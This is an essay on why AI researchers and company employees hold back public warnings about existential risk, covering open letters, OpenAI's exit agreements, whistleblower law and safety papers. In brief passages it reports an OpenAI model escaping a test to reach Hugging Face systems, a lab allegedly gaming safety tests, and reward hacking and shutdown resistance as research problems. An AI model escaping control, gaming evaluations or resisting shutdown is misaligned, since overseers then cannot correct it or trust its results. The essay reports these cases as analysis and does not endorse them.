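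More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day it came out. Many of them had not signed the pause letter, as Meyer (2023) noted. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about loss of control, signed as Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified each signatory by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta had signed.

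The 2015 letter from the same circles called for AI to be "robust and beneficial", while the new statement used the far more frightening word "extinction". It was easier to sign than the pause letter because it didn't call on anyone to stop doing anything, but this also limits what a signature reveals. Researchers could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 50% or at 1% and considered even that unacceptably high. Executives could sign and still approve larger training runs.

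Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He said people wrongly believed, even within AI, that there were only "a handful of doomers", when many researchers were "silently speaking among each other". This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance. Hendrycks was well placed to know, but he was also promoting the statement, and he didn't name anyone who had been hiding their concerns. Several of the best-known signatories had already spoken publicly. Russell had warned about AI for years, and earlier in 2023 Altman had said in an interview that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". If the statement did bring people into the open, they are more likely to be among the less famous signatories.

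### The objections

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, led AI research at Meta and did not sign. In a public debate in Toronto that June, he and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI did not pose an existential threat. Roose reported that skeptics considered the technology too immature for such fears. In July skeptics also signed a letter, published by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, in which they rejected the doomsday predictions of Altman and Elon Musk, according to Fortune (2023).

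Some critics objected to the role of the signatories' fame. The one-sentence statement contained no evidence or argument, so its persuasive force came entirely from who had signed it. *Existential Risk?*, a letter in the newsletter of deeplearning.ai, an education company founded by Andrew Ng, opens by noting that the signatories included scientists the writer "really" respected. The writer still didn't understand how AI was supposed to kill everyone, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

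Skill at building neural networks does not imply skill at predicting their effects, and Hinton's forecasts give some cause for doubt, since in eight years he had gone from "no sooner than 2070" to very soon. The best reply is that the organisers wanted to show what experts thought, which a list of experts can do. For years people had dismissed the danger by saying that no serious researcher believed in it. But the organisers overreached when their press release described the coalition as "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, because signatures can't establish that.

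Other critics thought the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) had answered the pause letter by saying that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reports that DAIR repeated this in May. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted "from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

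Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'," he wrote, in a tweet quoted by CNN (2023). His press release also said it was crucial to address the harm people were already suffering. These replies show that the two concerns are logically compatible, but they don't address the critics' point that attention is limited. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether extinction warnings distract the public.

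The people who signed the pause letter were closer to these critics than one would think from the argument. DAIR listed exploited labour among the real harms of AI. Winfield, one of the letter's early signatories, was angry that companies paid content moderators in Kenya so little to look at disturbing material and gave them no psychological help. He and DAIR shared much the same worry but disagreed about whether to support a letter that also warned of runaway machines.

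The harshest critics said the warnings served the companies. Dylan Baker of DAIR called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a "wall of shame", according to AIwire (2023). She also tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, wasted energy and the spread of bias, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. An editorial in Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, feeds competition between nations, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

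Some executives did stand to gain. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and Altman was also supporting government licences for makers of large models, which an established company could obtain more easily than a newcomer. But the charge doesn't fit Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or the professors on the list who had nothing to sell. Nor does it explain why Meta's leaders stayed away if fear was good for business. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who accused the companies of bluffing, allowed that most of the signatories "mean well."

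Whatever its merits, this criticism made speaking out riskier in a new way. A researcher who raised the risk of extinction might have seemed like a crank before 2023, and after May colleagues might also take her for a dupe of the AI companies. A junior researcher in a department that admired Bender's work could reasonably have found the second prospect just as off-putting as the first.

### What changed afterwards

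The statements attracted attention. Struckman and Kupiec counted over 50,000 signatures on the pause letter in less than two months, and thought it had helped make the risks of AI "almost as mainstream as AI itself". The Nature editorial complained that doomsday talk was dominating the debate. Supporters and critics therefore agreed that the subject had become much more prominent, though neither measured the change.

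The effect of the statements would be hard to isolate, even with a careful count of newspaper articles or research papers. GPT-4 came out about a week before the pause letter. Hinton's departure and the May statement followed within ten weeks of the letter, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. Any of these could have made editors more willing to run a story about extinction, or researchers more willing to cite one.

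The AI Impacts surveys offer a rough check on researchers' private opinions. The median estimate of the danger was the same in autumn 2023 as in 2022, before ChatGPT, so neither the chatbot nor the statements had visibly changed the typical researcher's view by then. The May statement was meant to reveal opinions rather than change them, so it didn't fail by its own standard. The median had risen by December 2024, but much more capable systems had appeared in between.

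The UCL survey of June 2024 offers evidence on whether talk of extinction distracted researchers from present harms. A year after the May statement, they still named misuse and misinformation far more often than existential risk. There is no matching survey from before 2023, so their attention may have shifted a little, but it had plainly not moved from present harms to extinction.

Neither survey shows whether the statements made researchers readier to speak and better informed about each other's views, as Krueger and Hendrycks wanted. Someone could still check what each signatory on the published list had said about extinction before signing. Those who had said nothing may be examples of Hendrycks's "coming-out", and an interviewer could ask them whether they had been afraid to speak or, like Bengio, had only just begun to worry.

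## OpenAI's exit agreements and the cost of speaking for company employees

Hinton left Google so that he could discuss AI without weighing the effect on Google's business, and he mentioned no contract stopping him. OpenAI, by contrast, used contracts to restrict what departing staff could say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked them to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused.

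### What departing staff had to sign

Technology companies often pay employees largely in equity. As Business Insider explains, employees accept a lower starting salary in return for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. The shares vest over time, and most people think of vested equity as their own, like wages they have already been paid.

An easily missed clause in OpenAI's joining paperwork required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days or forfeit their vested units, the company's equivalent of shares. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past grievances, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date.

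*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the exit agreement. The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This could cover true statements, which can be derogatory even though they are not normally defamatory. Anyone who broke the promise became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", which could be far more than they owned.

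The agreement didn't forbid former employees from discussing AGI risk in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly warned of extinction himself, so agreeing with him would hardly have disparaged the company. But former employees couldn't safely say that OpenAI was handling the danger badly, which is the part of a warning that insiders are best placed to give.

Another clause required her to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Piper wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Companies often keep severance terms private so that departing employees can't use each other's deals to bargain. At OpenAI the secrecy also misled outsiders, who could take a former employee's silence as a sign that she had no complaint because they didn't know she wasn't free to make one.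 Many current employees didn't know what they would have to sign when they left.

The LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. The estimate is based on a list of former staff rather than a count of signatures, and several people on the original list turned out not to have signed.

### One leaver's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign its exit agreement, saying he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. TIME puts the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

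OpenAI gave some other departing employees just a week to consider the agreement, according to Gizmodo's summary of documents obtained by Vox. When one man declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company switched from telling him it could cancel his units to telling him it could bar him from selling them. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can sell only when it arranges a sale, so being permanently barred would have left him with units of little use to him.

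To see how hard the choice was, suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI with $2 million in total wealth, $1.7 million of it in vested units. The sums are invented, but the proportion matches Kokotajlo's. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps everything but can never criticise OpenAI. If she refuses, she might lose the units or never be able to sell them. If the chance of that is 50%, she loses $850,000 on average.

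That average understates the cost, because the last few hundred thousand dollars matter more to her than the first. Economists often allow for this by assuming that people value the logarithm of their wealth, so that losing half of it hurts equally from any starting point. The certain sum C, in millions of dollars, that she would find exactly as good as the gamble then satisfies

ln C = p ln 0.3 + (1 − p) ln 2.

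At p = 0.5, C is about 0.77, so refusing is as bad as a sure loss of $1.2 million. At p = 0.1, refusing is still as bad as a sure loss of about $350,000.

In return she gets a right she may never use. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will want to criticise OpenAI, the right has to be worth five times its cost if she does want to use it, which is about $6 million at p = 0.5 and $1.7 million at p = 0.1. Most of the benefit of a useful warning would go to strangers.

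A departing employee who refused to sign the exit agreement still wouldn't be free to say everything she knew. Staff promise confidentiality when they join, and Kokotajlo said that this promise still bound him after he left. She could argue that OpenAI's published safety plan was inadequate, but she couldn't reveal that she had watched managers ignore it.

One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that anyone who believes AGI is coming would be foolish to keep the equity, because either everyone will die or there will be a utopia in which today's savings hardly matter. Others replied that such a person might care about her family's next few decades, or want to donate the money to safety research while it can still help. A researcher who fears AGI can also want a pension because she is unsure when AGI will arrive.

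### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first story. In the apology, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' equity. His signature means he had every opportunity to know about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he read the documents.

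His first point may well be true, but it doesn't make the threat harmless. Even if the researcher in the example thought OpenAI was 90% likely to be bluffing, refusing would still cost her the equivalent of $350,000.

According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former staff in a memo on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers and not to enforce existing ones, except in agreements where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly describes the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

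Kokotajlo had risked his equity but did not lose it, and six days after Vox's first report, OpenAI dropped a policy it had applied for years. Few people who speak out against an employer get results so quickly. But he and Piper had exposed a contract, which OpenAI could withdraw with almost no loss. OpenAI would lose far more by delaying a model in response to a warning about AGI.

The terms of release also varied. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, commented on the LessWrong post that his email freed him from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause. He therefore didn't think he could tell anyone about the release, and said nothing until he had asked for and received permission. Others got an email saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it.

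As a remedy, the post asked everyone who was free to speak to say so. It borrowed the idea from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website saying that the company has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company removes the notice, and readers can infer why. In the same way, if two former colleagues announce that OpenAI has released them and a third says nothing, her silence becomes more noticeable. At the time of the post's count, only five people had publicly reported a release.

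### What held former staff back

OpenAI's promise not to enforce the contract is about as close as this subject comes to a natural experiment. If the contract had been preventing hundreds of warnings, many should have appeared after that promise. Some former staff did speak in the following weeks, but nowhere near hundreds.

One reason may be that the contract had mattered less than it seemed. One signer, evidently Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented under the LessWrong post that she had assumed at the time that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Later legal advice suggested that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She couldn't recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions.

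Barnes nonetheless thought that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She first blamed confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person has seen inside a company. She also blamed the companies' informal power, since a company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Her last reason was that researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

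Her account supports the claim that insiders hold back, but it suggests that the most notorious cause, the non-disparagement clause, was secondary to wanting to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The company could not remove that motive by withdrawing the clause in a memo. She is only one person, and she had already sold her equity, so her testimony doesn't settle how colleagues with more at stake felt.

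### The "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell. The letter describes risks that range from deeper inequality to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". It argues that AI companies know a great deal about these risks that outsiders don't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It also argues that confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

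The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
2. to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
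4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the boldest, because it asks companies to tolerate leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until one does, they thought people should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Six of the eight former employees signed openly, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees who did. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous even though the company had just renounced its exit terms. Those terms applied to people who left, so these four presumably had more ordinary worries, such as their jobs or their standing with managers.

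William Saunders, another named signatory, had resigned from OpenAI in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. His later decision to sign fits the idea that the exit agreement had been keeping people quiet, but he may simply have wanted more time, or others to speak alongside him. The letter gave no details of any hidden danger, so it is evidence that thirteen insiders felt constrained, but not of what most of them would have disclosed.

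### Lawful but dangerous

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower law couldn't help them, because it focuses on illegal activity. Unlike a banker who discovers false accounts, an engineer who thinks his company can't control the model it is about to train may have no broken law to report.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, but protects only government employees. Laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would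 have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only if they concern a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would not cover an employee's warning that a model might kill ten people.

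The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies nationwide. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration under a clause she had signed in advance. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill covers former employees and contractors and gives people six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

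Both standards suit a researcher with a particular hazard to report better than one who fears AGI in general. Suppose he thinks his company has a 10% chance of causing human extinction in the 2030s. That risk is easily large enough for California's threshold, but a court might doubt that it is "specific". Legal 500 describes the federal bill as meant to give employees a safe way to report to the government, which is different from giving a newspaper interview. The law could therefore work well without doing much to reduce researchers' public silence about AGI.

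Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. That bill was still pending on 5 November.

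*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. The bill has supporters in both parties, so timing may matter more than the election result, because any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January has to start again. SB 53 is also at risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, although the draft it grew out of had its own whistleblower protections.

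Even under a good law, employees may struggle to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Colleagues who see it happen may decide to keep quiet, whichever side is telling the truth.

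### What employees said in confidence

Two months before Piper's story, staff at the leading companies had described their worries to the consultancy Gladstone AI, on condition that it didn't name them. The US State Department had commissioned Gladstone to report on the national security risks of advanced AI. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reports that Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

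One employee described a "lax approach to safety" that came from not wanting to slow the work down. Another thought their company couldn't contain an AGI that tried to escape, even though the company expected to build one soon. Others said security was too weak to stop a capable attacker from stealing the models. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions it knew in advance.

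These accounts from company employees are more specific than anything in the surveys of academics, which mostly leave such employees out. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, called his team "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who weren't convinced that their employers would avoid a catastrophe. He said it was hard to overstate how concerned some of them were.

The interviews show that some insiders said things in private that they weren't saying in public, but they don't show how common such fears were. The 200 experts included many people from outside the companies, and Gladstone didn't say how many employees were worried. It also chose which remarks to publish, and because it was arguing for strong government action, the most alarming remarks were the most useful to it.

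In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% gave fear of an industry blacklist as a reason and 40% gave fear of losing equity or vesting.

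The published figures don't include a sample size or an explanation of how Movchan found its respondents, so they are very weak evidence. The 82% could come from fifty people who answered a post about toxic workplaces or from a careful sample of a thousand. "AI workers" might mean researchers at OpenAI or the sales staff of a chatbot company. The question is also so broad that the 82% would include a programmer who once let his boss exaggerate a product's accuracy, whatever he thinks about AGI.

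Another result gives reason for caution about Movchan's survey. In it, 72% of respondents said they would personally support a pause in AI capability, whereas only 34% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 favoured even a slower pace. The alarming events of 2026 could have changed many minds, but an unusual sample or a leading question could also explain the gap.

The answer about equity is at least plausible, because equity can discourage criticism even when no contract clause forbids it. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing" about what would happen to them. He didn't say this affected what he said in public, and he suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their shares. Still, someone in his position would lose money if people believed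 his warning and the company's value fell.

### The case for staying inside

Many of the employees who spoke to Gladstone thought that if they blew the whistle, they would probably lose their ability to influence important decisions, which is a more respectable reason for silence than money.

There are serious reasons for employees to raise concerns inside the company rather than in public. An employee can object to a launch while there is still time to change it, whereas newspapers usually learn of it afterwards. She can also run experiments on models that outsiders can't access. If everyone who fears AGI resigns, only people who don't fear it will be left to build it. Employees also promise confidentiality when they join. Companies could hardly let safety staff see their most sensitive work if those staff published whatever alarmed them, and a leaked technical detail might help a less careful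 rival. Even the "Right to Warn" letter accepts that employees should protect trade secrets. Barnes kept to her agreement partly because she wanted companies to trust her with the confidential information she would need to test their models.

Former staff's accounts give the argument mixed support at best. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after one year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If the team's leaders couldn't get the company to prioritize safety, a junior researcher had reason to doubt that she could.

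Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked at OpenAI, tried to raise concerns inside the company. He says he wrote a memo about its poor security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and was reprimanded. The company later fired him, citing a leak of information that he says was not confidential. This is one side of a dispute, but by his account he lost his job for raising concerns internally, which is what people who argue for staying inside a company recommend.

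Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). They may have left for many reasons, but departures on that scale weaken the case for staying. An objection carries more weight when the person raising it has nine allies in the meeting rather than four, so each departure makes it a little more reasonable for the next person to leave.

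All this testimony comes from people for whom staying didn't work. An employee who persuaded her managers to delay a dangerous model would probably still be there, and confidentiality would stop her from telling anyone. Outsiders therefore hear about the failures of inside influence far more often than its successes. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking an employee's claim that she is doing good from the inside, and her salary and unvested shares give her a financial incentive to believe it.

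Barnes liked a proposal that would spare employees some of this choice. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development if a model reached a given level of danger. Its staff could then anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to those statements, so a researcher could correct the record and keep her job. But the company would still choose which statements to mark, and on a team of six, her manager might easily guess who had written a caveat.

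## How research papers and universities handle existential risk

University researchers don't sign exit agreements like OpenAI's, and tenure makes it hard to dismiss a professor for an opinion. Yet Critch and Krueger (2020) knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, so they wrote one, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The lack of earlier work suggests that contracts and equity were not the main obstacles to speech. Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley, and David Krueger, who later proposed the one-sentence statement on extinction, was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

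### Four reasons for a gap

ARCHES is more than 100 pages long and covers 29 research directions, such as making systems explain themselves or hand over control safely when people shut them down. For each one, Critch and Krueger describe how the work might help prevent extinction and how it might backfire. They write that if they had kept only directions with no possible bad side effects, the document would have been "very empty".

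Their preface suggests four reasons why so little technical writing existed:

1. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult objective for any single researcher.
2. Computer scientists had no habit of assessing in their papers the harm that a new technology might do.
3. Most work that bears on existential safety also bears on smaller problems, and researchers explain it by the smaller problems because those are concrete.
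4. Science fiction made the idea famous before scholars took it seriously, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Only the last of these four factors resembles fear, and it is closer to embarrassment than to fear of punishment. A researcher who works on switching off warehouse robots and mentions only warehouses may have no larger worry to hide. Critch and Krueger say the factors "might" explain the gap, but they did not survey anyone. The gap is also narrower than it sounds. They list five earlier AI safety agendas, one of which has "superintelligence" in its title, and complain that such agendas didn't discuss human extinction openly and at length.

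They named the subject but declined to argue that the danger was likely. They wrote that their primary goal was neither to make that case nor to show that existential safety should override other ethical priorities. They were writing mainly for AI researchers who were already somewhat interested in the problem and wanted to know what to work on. They thought it very hard to forecast whether a line of research would raise or lower the risk, but possible to steer the research in a safer direction.

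Critch and Krueger did need some reason to look at human technology at all, and for this they used Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n periods without the event, the chance of it in the next period is

1 / (n + 2).

Nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped people out in those 100 centuries, so the chance that it will do so in the next one is about 1/102, or just under 1%. So if people go extinct this century, they will most probably have caused it themselves. A reader can accept this and still think extinction is very unlikely. ARCHES could therefore be useful both to someone who put the risk at 1% and to someone who put it at 50%, but it gave doubters little reason to change their minds.

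Critch and Krueger regarded silence as a problem. They list impaired discussion of existential safety among the "hazardous social conditions" that might lead to catastrophe, alongside unsafe races to develop AI.

### The cleaning robot

Their third reason, that authors prefer concrete applications, fits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's best-known papers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

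A cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way (a side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). Its owners can't check every decision about what to throw away, so it has to behave well with little supervision (scalable oversight). It must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while it experiments with mopping (safe exploration). What it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

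"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes reward hacking, the same gap between measure and intent that Bostrom illustrated with paperclips, but the harm in its example is a dirty floor rather than the loss of a planet. Amodei and colleagues chose this smaller scale deliberately, because they thought the public focus on superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They listed Bostrom's institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under "Futurist Community" and contrasted that community's work with their own empirical study of modern systems.

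The precision was worth having. Amodei and colleagues turned the fear that an AGI would gather influence into a design question: could engineers penalise a system for having influence? One existing measure, called empowerment, is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions A and the resulting state of the world S′:

E = max I(A; S′).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose an agent can either press or not press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. With only two options, E is at most one bit, so a penalty on E would hardly restrain the agent. Anyone can check this flaw without having an opinion about superintelligence. The paper also suggests experiments, such as training a speech recogniser to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. A doctoral student could finish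 and publish that experiment.

The approach reached readers well beyond the futurists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list a "commonly cited taxonomy", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses both the problems and the robot. The talk of accidents may not be what won people over, since the original paper came from prestigious institutions just as machine learning was booming.

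Amodei and colleagues, however, say almost nothing about a system that resists correction, although this is central to the argument for existential risk. They mention the problem of an agent that stops a person from switching it off, but only to call it "an interesting problem in its own right". They don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or discuss competition between companies. Near the end they write that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge". *Revisited* instead matched three of the problems to real cases and found gaps in how such frameworks address those cases.

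Critch and Krueger thought the overlap between small problems and large ones was "a feature, not a bug", because it lets people with different worries collaborate. But they warned that a technique could create a false sense of security if it works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones. For example, testing safeguards on a robot too weak to stop its owner from unplugging it can't show whether they would work on a robot strong enough to do so.

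There is little evidence that the 2016 paper was meant to disguise worries about extinction, although Amodei later became head of Anthropic and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He and his colleagues wrote openly that they expected practical work to help with long-term risks as well as short-term ones. They also cited as an inspiration informal pieces on AI safety that two of them had already published, where readers could find their wider views. Someone who read only the formal literature would have seen the robot example instead.

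The number of safety papers at a conference is a poor guide to how many authors are thinking about extinction, because "safety" covers both kinds of work. The paper on accented speech counts as safety work under the 2016 definition, but Critch and Krueger would count it towards existential safety only if the method might carry over to far more capable systems.

### Peer review and senior colleagues

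Some computer scientists had already criticized their field for lacking a habit of writing about harm, which is Critch and Krueger's second reason. In 2018 Brent Hecht and other members of the ACM Future of Computing Academy, part of the field's main professional society, compared their colleagues to doctors who write about the benefits of a treatment and ignore its side effects. Hecht's group proposed, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, that peer reviewers require authors to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

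In 2020 the NeurIPS conference began asking authors for a statement of broader impact. Under such a rule, an author no longer looks odd for raising possible harm. The rule probably does less to encourage discussion of extinction than of bias or privacy, because a researcher who writes about faster image recognition would struggle to connect the work to human extinction in one paragraph, and a reviewer would struggle to judge the attempt.

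Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has described more direct pressure. In a 2021 survey of objections to AI risk, he reports that after a paper on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, "some senior researchers" contacted its authors, concerned about how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. He doesn't name them or say how many there were. A polite email about funding is far from a threat, but it would weigh more heavily on a student who will soon need references and a job than on a professor.

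### The "keep it quiet" argument

Yampolskiy lists the senior researchers' argument under the name "Keep it Quiet". Its supporters think public talk of AI risk may endanger research funding, bring on government regulation and damage the field's reputation. At worst, it could cause another AI winter, like the slumps that followed earlier hype. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Stuart Russell also describes technical audiences who accept that the problems are real and then find reasons not to tackle them, including that "it's best not to mention them at all".

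Someone who makes this argument, unlike a sceptic, may think the warning is true. If many researchers reasoned this way, the gap between their private and public views would be large. Yampolskiy records the argument, which he classes among "biased objections", but doesn't say how many researchers hold it. His list of objections for future study includes a blunter one, the fear that important AI researchers will be angry and retaliate.

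The prediction that warnings would cause funding to collapse has fared badly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison showing that, after more than a decade of prominent warnings, AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Investment might have been even higher without the warnings, but there has been no AI winter. The prediction that warnings would lead to regulation has fared better, as California's SB 53 shows. Whether that is a reason to stay silent depends on whether the regulation is needed, and silence would keep people from discussing that.

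### The case for restraint

A better argument for holding back, one that doesn't rely on the field's interests, is that peer review exists to remove claims nobody can check. A paper arguing that AGI will probably kill everyone has no experiment for a referee to repeat, and she can't easily say what result would prove it wrong. If she recommends rejection, she isn't suppressing a warning, because she would do the same to a paper claiming that AGI will certainly cure ageing.

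Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a 2015 interview in which Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, supported raising awareness and scoping out possibilities but compared work on specific safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Safety has to fit a context, he said, and this one was "still absurdly speculative". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that researchers had already published a lot of safety work without a superintelligent machine to test. But publishing that work doesn't show that it will fit such a machine if one is built.

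Yampolskiy concedes in the 2021 survey that evidence of risk from future superintelligent systems is "not as strong" as for existing ones, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also suggests that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", weakens the sceptics' case. A journal that accepted this reasoning would have no grounds for rejecting a paper about any disaster an author could imagine.

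False alarms also use up credibility. Imagine that one in ten of the dangers that scientists suspect is real. In an outspoken field they warn the public about 90% of the real ones and 50% of the false ones, so the share of warnings that are correct is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 17%.

In a cautious field they warn about only 50% of the real dangers, but just 5% of the false ones. Now the share is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) ≈ 53%.

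In this invented example, a minister would be right to take the cautious field's warnings about three times as seriously as the outspoken field's, but the cautious scientists say nothing about half of the real dangers, while the outspoken ones miss a tenth. Any field that makes its standards stricter faces the same trade-off. It is usually worth accepting, because people survive the first disaster and learn from it. Those who worry about extinction object that nobody would survive that disaster to learn from it.

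### Climate scientists and the ice sheets

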